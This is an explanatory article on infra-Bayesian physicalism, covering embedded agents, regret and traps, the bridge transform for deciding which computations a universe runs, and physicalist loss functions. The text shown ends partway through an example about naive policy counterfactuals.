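# Can infra-Bayesian physicalist agents learn? The open conjectures and the monotonicity principle

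## What physicalist agents are and what it would mean for them to learn

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of agents that regard themselves as part of the universe. An agent here is any program that receives observations and chooses actions to keep some measure of loss low. Most theories of such programs draw a boundary between the agent and the world. A physicalist agent instead reasons about a universe that may contain one run of its own program, many runs, or none. The open question is whether such an agent is sure to learn, meaning that with enough experience it does almost as well as an agent that knew from the start how the world works. The theory's developers expect that it is, but nobody has proved it.

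Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the foundations of AI alignment), published the theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism with Alexander Appel in late 2021. A few months later she explained it in episode 14 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research. Marcus Ogren, who has since proposed changes to the theory, describes it in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) as a formal version of computationalist metaphysics, the view that whether a thing exists depends on whether the universe runs a particular computation somewhere. That makes "physicalism" a slightly odd label, and Kosoy has renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, which she considers closer to the vocabulary of academic philosophy. She chose the new name after writing her overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023),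 which uses the old one, and probably after 2 April 2025, since Ogren's post of that date also uses the old name (though a colleague's usage is weaker evidence than her own).

Kosoy and Appel proved basic mathematical properties of their construction, but no learning guarantee. The conjectures about physicalist agents are mostly sentences in forum posts or comments where someone working on the theory writes that some result ought to hold. They usually have no number or formal statement, and sometimes the definitions that a formal statement would need don't exist yet.

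### Agents outside their world

In the usual model of a learning agent, the agent sends actions to the environment, the environment sends observations back, and nothing else passes between them. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, and the prior weight of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit in the program that generates the environment. It updates on its observations by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a benchmark for what an agent could do with unlimited computing power.

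No actual machine fits the two-part picture. As Kosoy points out in AXRP, something existed before the agent did, something will exist if the agent is gone, and someone may modify the agent in between. A Cartesian hypothesis covers only which observations follow which actions, so it cannot describe any of this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the difficulties, adds that the agent's models of the world have to fit inside the world, and that the agent has to reason about itself as one more physical system, with parts that can change or work against each other. MIRI uses the term "naturalized induction" for the resulting problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world it is part of.

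Part of that problem bears directly on learning. Suppose a physicist's theory of everything consists of a few equations about quantum fields. A Cartesian agent can't use the theory by itself as a hypothesis, because the agent's hypotheses have to predict camera pixels and the equations contain no camera. The agent also needs a bridge rule, which is a description that locates the agent within the physical state, turns field values near the lens into pixels, and turns motor commands back into field values. The equations may be short and elegant, but Kosoy calls the bridge rule "something monstrous".

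A simplicity prior gives longer hypotheses less weight, so a 500-bit bridge rule leaves the full hypothesis with 2^500 times less prior weight than the bare equations would have had. This penalty can be a bigger problem for action than for prediction. A defender of AIXI can reasonably reply that a pure predictor would recover after some early mistakes, since the number of serious errors grows only about in proportion to the length of the true hypothesis, and a machine with a camera takes in 500 bits of data almost at once. But an agent that must guess an n-bit password before it gets any reward needs on the order of 2^n attempts, so twenty more unknown bits can multiply the learning time by a million.

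A Cartesian agent can also give short descriptions to hypotheses that should have long ones. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over the camera, so that all the pixels go black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, at which point the fine-structure constant (the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) takes a new value. A physicist would reject this immediately, because nothing in the laws of nature singles out one camera and one towel. But "all pixels black" is among the shortest conditions that a Cartesian agent can write down. The hypothesis therefore takes only a few more bits to describe than ordinary physics does, and the agent has no data against it until the towel lands.

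Orseau and Ring had tried to extend AIXI to cover such problems in a paper called *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, but Kosoy thinks their solution had problems of its own and that they didn't follow it up much. She and Appel start instead with physicalist hypotheses, which describe the universe from a bird's-eye view, with no reference to the agent's senses. The agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. An operation called the bridge transform performs this search, which replaces the bridge rule. If the code doesn't run anywhere in a universe, the agent can more or less ignore that universe. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes a physicalist agent as one that doesn't regard itself as "inherently special".

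### Beliefs for an agent smaller than its world

Bayesian learning has trouble with a universe that contains the agent, even before bridge rules come up. Its guarantees mostly assume realizability, which means that the true environment is one of the hypotheses in the prior. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post from the SERI MATS training programme for alignment researchers, gives two reasons why an agent in the real world can't count on that. The agent has no space for a complete model of a universe larger than itself. And if it somehow had one, the model would include a prediction of the agent's next action, which the agent could look up and contradict.

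The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which a predictor, Omega, sets up the agent's options based on what it predicts the agent will do. Omega simulates the agent, so the agent can't also simulate Omega.

Infra-Bayesianism, the older theory that the physicalist one builds on, is an attempt to learn without assuming realizability. Each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, and the agent judges each action by its worst expected result across the set.

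Suppose a machine will either work or jam tomorrow. Assignment P puts the chance of a jam at 0.2 and assignment Q puts it at 0.8. The agent can rely on the machine, with a loss of 1 if it jams and 0 if it works, or do the job by hand, with a loss of 0.6 either way.

| Action | Expected loss under P | Expected loss under Q | Worst case | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the machine | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
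| Work by hand | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A Bayesian who gives P and Q equal weight relies on the machine, since 0.5 is less than 0.6, but an infra-Bayesian agent works by hand, since 0.6 is less than 0.8. Adding all the mixtures of P and Q to make the set convex doesn't change the infra-Bayesian agent's choice, because a mixture with weight w on Q has a jam probability of 0.2 + 0.6w, which is highest at w = 1, where the mixture is Q.

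In return for its caution, the agent gets a guarantee that holds across the whole set. If the real chance of a jam is anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, its expected loss is at most 0.6, and it doesn't need to know where in that range the truth lies. The Bayesian's figure of 0.5 is only as reliable as the average it comes from. Filan asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by simply averaging over the set. She answered that any average leads back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees generally require an environment that matches something in the prior.

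In the physicalist theory's sets, the probabilities in an assignment may also sum to less than one. Losses here are never negative and the missing probability contributes no loss, so adding a shrunken copy of an assignment never raises the worst case. Allowing smaller sums lets the theory rule out a possibility by deleting its probability and leaving the rest unchanged. For example, deleting "works" from Q leaves a total of 0.8, all on "jams", whereas Bayes' rule would scale it back up to 1.

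Sets of distributions earn their keep when an agent understands only part of its world. Filan and Kosoy discuss an agent that sees one bit a day and has ideas about the even days but not the odd ones. To put numbers on it, say that the bit is 1 with probability 0.9 on even days and 1/3 on odd days. Hypothesis A has the even days exactly right but also says 0.9 for the odd days. Hypothesis B has the odd days right and says 0.6 for the even days. Bayes' rule scores both hypotheses on every bit. On an average even day A gains about 0.23 over B in log-likelihood, and on an average odd day it loses about 0.93. The agent therefore becomes certain of B and stays wrong about the even days for ever, although the right answer about them was in its prior all along. (This takes hypotheses that disagree about the odd days. If A and B made the same mistake there, it would cancel.)

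An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify that even-day bits are 1 with probability 0.9 and place no restriction on odd-day bits, by including every distribution that fits the even-day claim. If that claim is correct, the set contains the true process whatever happens on odd days. A physicalist agent is always in this position because it will never model most of the universe in detail.

In an earlier interview, AXRP (2021), Kosoy also claimed that these sets solve Newcomb's problem and at least a very large class of similar puzzles in a completely formal way. But choosing well in a known puzzle is different from learning which puzzle one is in, and learning needs its own definitions.

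### Regret and learnable classes

Learning theorists compare an agent with the best it could have done. Let μ be an environment, let π be a policy (a rule that picks an action after each history), and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that a loss t turns from now counts γ^t times as much as a loss today. If the loss ℓ in each turn lies between 0 and 1, the overall loss is

L(π, μ, γ) = (1 − γ) · E[ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …]

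where the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The regret of π in μ is the gap between this loss and the smallest loss that any policy achieves in μ:

Reg(π, μ, γ) = L(π, μ, γ) − min over π′ of L(π′, μ, γ)

A class H of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one policy π(γ) for each discount factor, such that

for every μ in H, Reg(π(γ), μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

As γ goes to 1, the agent becomes patient, so a thousand turns of exploration lose it only a negligible fraction of its total utility. The order of the quantifiers matters: the designer must choose a single family, without knowing μ, that succeeds in every member of H. If the designer could choose after seeing μ, the definition would be trivial because every class would be learnable.

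The textbook learnable case is a bandit, an environment like a row of slot machines, each with fixed odds. The agent plays the machine with the best record so far and tries the others at a rate that falls towards zero. Much richer classes are also learnable, such as worlds with finitely many hidden states where the agent can always get from any state to any other. The rule of thumb in *Performance guarantees* is that a class is learnable if no mistake over a short period causes too much loss. If a countable class is learnable, a Bayesian agent that minimises its average loss under a prior will learn it, provided the prior gives every member some weight.

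All of this holds inside H, but low regret on H guarantees nothing outside it, as an example from the post shows. Suppose action A always gives a loss of 1 and action B a loss of 0, whatever the agent observes, and H contains only bandits. A policy plays A while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to B for good as soon as the pattern breaks. In a bandit the pattern breaks quickly. The agent plays A twice on average if each observation is a fair coin flip, and fewer than three times on average whatever the fixed odds. Its regret is therefore always below 3(1 − γ), which goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so the policy learns H by the definition above. But in a world where the observations always alternate, it takes the maximum loss forever. The post acknowledges that the example feels contrived, since it's unclear why anyone would end up with that agent, but the example does show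 that low regret inside a class doesn't automatically carry over to the world outside.

Infra-Bayesian regret deals with this by making each hypothesis a set B of environments instead of a single environment μ. The true environment then only has to belong to some hypothesis in the class. Let L(π, B, γ) be the largest loss of π over the members of B. Regret is the difference between L(π, B, γ) and the smallest worst-case loss that any policy achieves on B. When B contains the true environment and regret is small, the agent's actual loss is at most slightly above that smallest worst-case loss.

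How useful this is depends on B. If B contains every environment, it contains the true one but guarantees next to nothing. *Performance guarantees* calls the general guarantees that researchers can currently prove for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", but says the theory plausibly gets closer to the problem.

A physicalist agent's hypothesis, Θ, is a joint infra-Bayesian belief about what every program outputs and what state the physical universe is in. Its loss depends on which computations the universe runs, and must satisfy the monotonicity principle, an odd restriction under which running more computations never increases the loss. The universe has no slot reserved for the agent, so the agent's policy, π, instead determines what its program outputs wherever that program runs. Given a loss L(π, Θ) that accounts for all this, regret and learnability are defined as before. The open question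 is which classes of physicalist hypotheses are learnable, if any interesting ones are.

### Traps

The answer can't be "all of them", as a very small example shows. There are two environments, μ₁ and μ₂, and two actions, a and b. In μ₁, playing a on the first turn leads to a loss of 0 forever, and playing b leads to a loss of 1 forever. In μ₂ it's the reverse. Before its first move, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in.

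Let the policy play a with probability p. In μ₁ the policy's expected loss is 1 − p and the best possible loss is 0, so the policy's regret is 1 − p. In μ₂ its regret is p. The two regrets add to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Neither regret depends on the discount factor, so making the agent more patient doesn't help, and the class {μ₁, μ₂} isn't learnable.

An action like this is a trap because its consequences are irreversible and differ between hypotheses that the agent cannot yet tell apart. Irreversible harm alone would not make it a trap. If μ₁ were the only possibility, b would be just as disastrous, but the agent would avoid it and have no regret.

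Grouping environments into one infra-Bayesian hypothesis can bring regret to zero without removing a trap. If one hypothesis, B = {μ₁, μ₂}, contains both environments, the policy's worst-case loss is the larger of p and 1 − p. A coin flip minimizes this loss at 1/2, so its regret is zero. By the formal criterion, the agent has then learned everything there is to learn about B, but it still has an even chance of permanent harm. So anyone reading a low-regret theorem for physicalist agents would need to check which hypotheses it covers and how wide they are.

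Learning theorists usually handle traps by leaving them out of H. *Performance guarantees* says that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of traps, and calls this a big open question because the real world is full of them, "most notably death". Leaving them out is especially awkward for a physicalist agent, because its own destruction is an ordinary event in the universe it is supposed to model. Kosoy has since come to believe that traps make it impossible in general to learn hypotheses about the physical universe, and she now looks for guarantees about learning mathematics instead.

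## How the bridge transform infers which computations are running

A physicalist agent's loss depends on which computations the universe runs, so the theory needs a definition of "running" before anyone can ask whether the agent learns. Kosoy and Appel use a counterfactual test. As Kosoy puts it informally on AXRP, the universe runs a program if the physical world looks different depending on what the program outputs. They can't define running by pointing to processors, because a rule for finding processors among quantum fields would be another bridge rule. The bridge transform formalizes the counterfactual test. It takes a joint belief about programs and physics and returns a belief about which programs are running.

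### Computational universes and physical states

Take a finite set R of programs and a finite set Σ of possible outputs. A computational universe, y, assigns an output to every program in R, and Γ is the set of all such assignments:

Γ = Σ^R

With three yes/no programs, Γ has 2³ = 8 elements, only one of which is right about all three. An agent with limited computing power doesn't know which one. The programs whose outputs y specifies can be as small as one that computes 7 × 9 or as large as a complete simulation of someone's brain responding to a given input.

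Some programs never halt, and so have no output, but y assigns them one anyway. Kosoy argues that this does no harm, because nobody will ever get evidence about the output of such a program and the agent will therefore stay uncertain about it.

A finite set Φ represents the possibilities for the physical world. Each element x of Φ is a complete history of the universe, although it is called a state. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one can describe the world as a grid of cells and another as particles.

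A physicalist hypothesis, Θ, is an infra-Bayesian belief about pairs (y, x). Formally, it is a closed, convex set of contributions, which are probability assignments that total at most one. At least one contribution in the set must total exactly one. If a contribution is in the set, so is every contribution that gives no event a higher probability. The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any contribution in the set gives it.

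The belief has to be joint because all the information about what is running is in the link between programs and physics. Suppose someone runs a program on a computer. They don't know what the program will output or what number will appear on the screen, but they are sure that the two will match. Θ expresses this by giving no probability to pairs (y, x) in which the two differ. Kosoy calls such a link entanglement, although it has nothing to do with quantum mechanics.

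Kosoy wants the agent's prior to favour simple hypotheses but otherwise to allow any pattern of entanglement, including none. She expects the agent's observations to narrow down which objects compute which programs, so nobody has to tell it.

### Manifest facts

The transform adds a third item, α, to each pair. This is a subset of Γ, and it contains the computational universes that the physical world does not tell apart. Kosoy and Appel call the information in α the physically manifest facts. For two programs, P and Q, that each output 0 or 1, let "10" mean that P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0. Here are some of the possible values of α:

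| α | What someone could read off the physical world | What is running |
|---|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing about either output | Neither program |
| {10, 11} | P outputs 1 | P only |
| {00, 11} | The outputs are equal | Neither program fully |
| {10} | P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0 | Both programs |

A smaller α means that more computations are running. The bridge transform uses sets of universes instead of a list of running programs because a list could not express the case in the third row, where the world reveals a relation between two outputs but neither output by itself.

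This is a much broader notion of running than a computer scientist would use. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, 7 × 9 runs if anything in the physical universe depends on the answer. It is enough that someone once typed it into a working calculator, did it in their head or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. But an agent can know something about a result without the full computation running. It might use a rule of thumb to rule out some outputs, which shrinks α but doesn't reduce it to a single answer.

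α also has no place for the number of times a program runs. Kosoy defends this in AXRP with a series of cases. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of a program, and perhaps they still do if someone moves them into the same room. But what about one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays? She sees no clear place to draw the line, and concludes that the number of copies receiving the same input isn't well defined. The theory can still represent an agent's program running on two different inputs, because it treats these as two separate entries in R.

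Whatever α is, it must contain the true computational universe, since the physical world can't reveal something false about mathematics. The set of pairs that meet this requirement is

elΓ = {(y, α) : y ∈ α}

For a single program with output 0 or 1, elΓ has four elements. The program is running in (0, {0}) and (1, {1}), but not in (0, {0, 1}) or (1, {0, 1}).

### The definition

The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of contributions over triples (y, α, x). In Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1, a contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

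1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ
2. for every function s: Γ → Γ, pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ

The first condition says that θ gives positive probability only to triples in which y is a member of α.

The second condition is easier to read as a procedure. We choose any function s that maps each computational universe to another one or to itself. In every triple in θ, we change y to s(y) and leave α and x alone ((s × id)∗). We then delete the probability of any triple whose new universe lies outside its α (χ), and forget α (pr). Θ must already contain the remaining contribution over pairs. θ belongs to Br(Θ) only if it passes this test for every s.

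The set α represents the claim that physics is the same for all the computational universes in it. If the claim is true, then exchanging one of these universes for another while holding the physical state fixed should give a combination that the hypothesis already allows. The procedure discards any exchange that leaves α, because it would contradict a manifest fact. The computational universe may therefore change freely as long as the facts that physics "knows" (Kosoy and Appel's word) stay the same.

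A contribution that puts all its probability on one triple (y, α, x) passes exactly when the hypothesis Θ allows certainty in (y′, x) for every y′ in α. Suppose a screen always shows a program's output and is showing 0. Then α = {0, 1} fails, because Θ doesn't allow the output to be 1 while the screen shows 0. Only α = {0} passes, so the program is running. If the screen instead stays dark whatever the program outputs, α = {0, 1} passes.

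Other definitions of the bridge transform are conceivable, and Kosoy and Appel justify this one mostly by its mathematical properties, and less by the intuition about changing the computational universe. For example, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I*, an appendix to the original work, proves as a sanity check that forgetting α in Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ, so the transform doesn't alter the agent's original belief.

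*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the transform to a quantum system, expresses a reservation about condition 2. Γ has a natural structure, with one output for each program, but an arbitrary s can ignore this structure and scramble the outputs of all the programs at once. The post says that using every such s "doesn't feel fully principled as of now", though it suggests that its results might still hold under some change to the definition.

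### One program and a light

Most physical evidence about a program is less decisive than a working screen. Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1, and the only physical fact is whether a light is green or red. The light is green with probability 0.7 if the output is 0 and 0.4 if the output is 1. The agent doesn't know the output, so Θ allows any probability from 0 to 1 that it is 1.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here it is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The distributions share the remaining 0.7 of the probability, with 0.4 on green and 0.3 on red.

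These odds could arise if the light's color depended on the program with probability 0.3, with green for output 0 and red for output 1. With probability 0.7, the color would not depend on the program, and the odds of green to red would be 4 to 3. No mechanism of this kind can produce the same odds if the color depends on the program with probability less than 0.3.

The bridge transform gives the same number. This contribution assumes that the output is 0 and makes "not running" as likely as it can:

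| Output y | Manifest facts α | Light x | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} (running) | green | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0, 1} (not running) | green | 0.4 |
| 0 | {0, 1} (not running) | red | 0.3 |

Since y is always 0 here, only two cases need checking. If s leaves 0 unchanged, dropping α gives green 0.7 and red 0.3, which matches the hypothesis for output 0. If s changes 0 to 1, the first row disappears because 1 is not in {0}, and the other rows become output 1 with green 0.4 and red 0.3. The hypothesis allows green 0.4 and red 0.6 for output 1, so it also allows these numbers, which are no larger. The contribution therefore belongs to Br(Θ), and it gives "not running" a probability of 0.7.

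No contribution can give "not running" a higher total probability. If a contribution gave "not running and green" a probability of 0.5, a function s that sends both outputs to 1 would put at least 0.5 on output 1 with a green light, but the hypothesis allows at most 0.4. The same argument with output 0 limits "not running and red" to 0.3. The upper probability that the program is not running is therefore 0.7, which is one minus the total variation distance. By Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.6, this formula holds for any pair of distributions.

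The upper probability that the program is running is 1, which we can show by changing α to {0} in every row of the table. If s leaves 0 alone, the result is the same as before. If s changes 0 to 1, every row disappears, leaving a contribution of zero, which belongs to every hypothesis. So the probability that the program is running can be anything from 0.3 to 1, and the upper probabilities of "running" and "not running" add up to 1.7.

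| Chance of green for output 0 / output 1 | Total variation distance | Upper probability of not running | Upper probability of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent finds its own code by the same test. In Kosoy's example, the code takes a red room as input and outputs a choice of which hand to lift. If the physical world in a hypothesis would look different depending on that choice, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

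### Why the transform never rules a program out

The last column of the table is always 1 because of downward closure (Proposition 2.4). If a contribution belongs to Br(Θ), replacing any α in it with a smaller set that contains the same y gives another contribution in Br(Θ). This holds because condition 2 deletes at least as much probability when α is smaller, so what remains is no larger than before, and Θ contains every contribution that is no larger than one of its members.

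The extreme case is to shrink every α to {y}, which means every program in R is running. Br(Θ) always contains contributions like this, whatever the physical hypothesis. So the transform can establish that a program is running, as it does for the working screen, but it can never establish that one is not, even for the dead screen. Downward closure also leads to the monotonicity principle, because the worst case can always include any computation the agent would prefer not to run.

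Kosoy and Appel justify this one-sidedness on the grounds that a closer look at the world may reveal small features that depend on further computations. Suppose that a technician opens the box behind the light and finds a memory cell that always holds the program's output. The physical state now includes both the light and the cell, and the upper probability of "not running" falls from 0.7 to 0. If the transform had assigned a probability of exactly 0.3 to the program running, based on the light alone, the memory cell would have contradicted it. It instead allowed any probability from 0.3 to 1, so the new value of 1 is consistent with the earlier result.

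Two refinement properties make this precise. The first, Proposition 2.9, is about an agent that becomes more certain without changing its description of the world:

if Θ₁ ⊆ Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) ⊆ Br(Θ₂)

A smaller set of contributions is a more informative belief. Suppose the agent at first knows only that output 0 makes the light green with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. The probability could be 0.4, the same as for output 1, so the upper probability of "not running" is 1. Once the agent learns that the probability of green is 0.7, the upper probability of "not running" drops to 0.7. Learning more can lower the upper probability or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

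Proposition 2.10 covers a change to a more detailed description. Let Φ₂ be the detailed state space, let Φ₁ be the coarse one, and let t: Φ₂ → Φ₁ be the map that forgets the extra detail. For a hypothesis Θ about the detailed states,

(id × t)∗ Br(Θ) ⊆ Br((id × t)∗ Θ)

On the left, the agent applies the transform to the light and the memory cell together, then forgets the cell. On the right, it forgets the cell first, then applies the transform to the light alone. The left-hand belief is at least as informative as the right-hand one and never contradicts it.

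Extra detail doesn't always reveal extra computations. By Proposition 2.11, the belief about manifest facts stays the same if the detailed state depends on the programs only through the coarse one, as a grainy photograph of the light would. Similarly, Kosoy (2021) proves in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that dropping programs from the hypothesis can only make the transform less informative about those that remain.

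The quantum post gives a less artificial example of refinement, in which an agent measures a quantum system. The example concerns the upper probability that no copy of the agent sees a particular history of observations. The post uses this quantity because the upper probability that some copy sees the history is always 1. One can always extend the physical model to include another copy that sees it.

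The post proves that the upper probability of a history going unseen doesn't always equal the ordinary quantum probability that the history doesn't occur. In the counterexample, adding a second possible measurement to the description of the world lowers the upper probability below the ordinary value. The two roughly agree at the extremes. The upper probability of going unseen is close to 1 for a very unlikely set of histories and close to 0 for a very likely set. This agreement is a reasonable sanity check on the transform, though only in a toy model.

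All of these results assume finite sets. When Γ and Φ are finite, a small change in Θ makes only a small change in Br(Θ), but this can fail when they are infinite. Suppose the physical state is a pointer anywhere between 0 and 1, which sits at 0 if the program outputs 0 and at a tiny distance from 0 if it outputs 1. At any distance above zero, someone could in principle read the output from the pointer, so the program is certainly running. At zero distance, the pointer's position is the same for both outputs, so this evidence disappears all at once. Kosoy and Appel think that a weaker kind of continuity survives in the infinite case. Any loss of continuity could matter for learning, because an agent usually approaches the true hypothesis without ever reaching it.

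### Why ordinary probabilities don't work

Using ordinary Bayesian beliefs in place of the sets causes a problem for the bridge transform, as the example of the dead screen shows. The screen stays dark whatever the program outputs. If the agent gives each output a probability of 1/2, Θ consists of this one distribution and everything below it.

The only contribution in Br(Θ) that totals one has the program running for certain, with α = {0} when the output is 0 and α = {1} when it is 1. This holds even though nothing physical depends on the program, so "not running" should also be possible. The natural candidate for "not running" puts 1/2 on (0, {0, 1}, dark) and 1/2 on (1, {0, 1}, dark). It fails because, if s sends both outputs to 0, the result gives output 0 a probability of 1, and the hypothesis never allows more than 1/2.

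Br(Θ) still contains contributions in which the program is not running, but if the probability of "not running" is m, the whole contribution can total at most 1 − m. The upper probability of "not running" is therefore only 1/2, when it should be 1. For a Bayesian hypothesis, the transform roughly implies that every program is always running, even when there is no physical evidence of it.

The cause is how the theory forms counterfactuals. To suppose that a program outputs 0, the agent keeps only the contributions in Θ that give output 1 a probability of zero. If the agent is completely uncertain about the output, some of these contributions still total one, so they are full probability distributions in which the output is 0. If the agent has committed to even odds, they total at most one half. Comparing how physics looks under different outputs requires contributions that total one for each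 output, and a single distribution can't supply them. So the sets of distributions that infra-Bayesianism introduced for robust guarantees are also needed to define which computations are running.

The same problem arises more simply when an agent is already certain of a computation's output. If Θ gives no probability to any universe in which 2 + 2 isn't 4, then by Proposition 2.7, α can't contain such a universe either. Under the transform, 2 + 2 therefore counts as running, whatever the universe contains.

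This seems to make "running" a matter of opinion, because Θ describes what the agent believes. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that has learned Θ is part of the universe, so the fact is physically present in the agent. A second agent that knows the first is a rational physicalist should therefore agree that the fact is manifest once the first has learned Θ. Kosoy and Appel claim only that this may give manifest facts a kind of objectivity, and they would like to see a formal theory of it. Their reply seems to work better for an agent that has learned a fact than for one that is only considering a hypothesis in which the fact holds.

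### Mixing hypotheses

An agent that is still learning has many hypotheses, each with a prior weight, and has to combine them. Averaging the hypotheses before applying the bridge transform can destroy the information that the transform needs.

Kosoy and Appel give an example with one program and one physical bit. Under hypothesis Θ₁ the bit always equals the program's output, and under Θ₂ it is always the opposite. Anyone who knows which hypothesis holds can read the output off the bit, so under either one the program is certainly running. In an equal-weight average of the two, an output of 0 gives a bit of 0 half the time (from Θ₁) and 1 half the time (from Θ₂), and an output of 1 gives the same odds. The bit then gives no information about the output, and the upper probability that the program is not running rises from 0 under each hypothesis to 1 under the average.

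Proposition 2.12 says that mixing can only lose information in this way. For any weight p,

p Br(Θ₁) + (1 − p) Br(Θ₂) ⊆ Br(p Θ₁ + (1 − p) Θ₂)

The left side, where the agent transforms each hypothesis before averaging, is always at least as informative as the right. The two sides are equal if the hypotheses' state spaces don't overlap, because the physical state then determines which hypothesis it belongs to and averaging loses no information.

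Kosoy and Appel therefore have the agent apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, forget the physical state, and only then take the average. If ζ(i) is the prior weight of hypothesis Θᵢ, the agent's overall belief is

Σᵢ ζ(i) · pr Br(Θᵢ)

where pr now means forgetting x and keeping the pair (y, α). Forgetting x is what makes the average possible, since one hypothesis may talk about particles and another about a grid of cells, but all of them share the same Γ.

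## How a physicalist agent scores its policies

The bridge transform gives the agent a belief about pairs (y, α), where y is a computational universe and α is the manifest facts about it. To choose a policy, the agent also needs a loss for each pair and a rule for supposing that it follows a given policy. The rule matters for learning because, under the most obvious version, the agent could never trust its own memory.

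### Losses over computations

A Cartesian agent's loss is a function of its actions and observations, which makes it hard to express preferences about things the agent never observes, such as a paperclip maximizer's preference for paperclips in places it can't see. A physicalist agent has a description of the whole universe, but each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, Φ, so a loss defined on the elements of one Φ may not apply to another. For example, a loss based on the number of paperclips isn't defined on states described in terms of quantum fields.

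Kosoy and Appel considered giving every hypothesis a translation from its physical states into a fixed vocabulary that includes paperclips. They rejected this because the translation would be another bridge rule, with the same problem as the towel on the camera. If a hypothesis already defines paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add a law that the fine-structure constant doubles when all of them are red.

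All hypotheses share the same Γ, however, so facts about computations keep their meaning from one hypothesis to the next. Kosoy and Appel therefore define the loss on elΓ, the set of consistent pairs (y, α):

L: elΓ → ℝ

To have paperclips as its goal, a physicalist agent needs a model of physics in which it can define a paperclip. Its loss is low if the universe runs computations of that model in which there are many paperclips.

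This means the agent must treat a thing and a simulation of it as equally good. On AXRP, Filan describes a quantum universe with a computer simulating classical physics, and a classical universe with a computer simulating quantum physics. Kosoy agrees that a physicalist loss can't really distinguish between the two. The agent also can't want chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. She acknowledges that some people will object to this, though others may find it liberating because they no longer have to worry about whether they live in a simulation.

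Physicalism also makes it easier in practice to compare agents' losses. The losses of two Cartesian agents with different sensors have different domains, so it takes work even to define what it means for the agents to want the same thing. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that all physicalist losses have the domain elΓ, and two agents have the same loss if their loss functions are equal.

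A selfish loss refers to the agent's own source code. In Kosoy's example, the agent wants the universe to run its code with an input that describes it having a nice bath and eating tasty food. An agent that cares about other people can use a loss that refers to programs representing them, or to one large program representing a society.

An agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life doesn't need to refer to itself. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal after four steps. The relevant computations are the programs that compute a cell's state from earlier states. A cell's state depends on 9 cells one step earlier and 81 cells four steps earlier.

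Kosoy and Appel count a finite region of the grid's history as real if it includes all the earlier cells that its later cells depend on, and if the universe runs the programs that derive the later states from the earlier ones. Suppose the loss is 0 if a glider completes its four-step move somewhere and 1 otherwise. If a laptop simulates a large enough patch of the grid while a glider crosses it, the loss is 0. If nothing in the universe runs such a computation, the agent assumes the worst about the uncomputed parts of the grid, and the loss is 1.

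Kosoy and Appel expect the same method to work for an agent that maximizes diamonds, with a theory of physics in place of the rules of the game. They don't know what to do if that theory is random.

An agent with a loss of this kind also has to count the computations in its own head. Learning often requires simulating things, and a detailed enough simulation of a suffering person is, on this view, a suffering person. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests that a fear of running such simulations may interfere with learning, in which case the agent might have to ignore whatever happens on one trusted computer. (The problem arises only in later versions of the theory, since the monotonicity principle doesn't let an agent object to a computation.)

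### Supposing that the agent follows a policy

The agent's source code, G, is a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. R includes the computation G(h) for every history h, and Gʸ(h) is the action it returns in the computational universe y. The agent starts out uncertain about these outputs. To suppose that it follows a policy π, the agent selects a set Cπ of pairs (y, α) that fit π and discards every contribution that gives any probability to pairs outside Cπ. This extends the earlier counterfactual about a single program's output to a whole policy.

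The naive counterfactual (Definition 1.4) holds the agent to its policy on every history:

Cπ(naive) = {(y, α) ∈ elΓ : Gʸ(h) = π(h) for every history h}

The trouble is that somebody could run the agent's code on a history that never took place. Suppose an agent performs a harmless test twice and then pulls one of two levers. In the green world, the test always shows a green light and the left lever is correct. In the red world, it always shows a red light and the right lever is correct. Pulling the wrong lever stops a program that the agent wants the universe to run, which adds 0.5 to the loss. The obvious policy, pulling left after two green lights and right after two red ones, has zero loss in both worlds.

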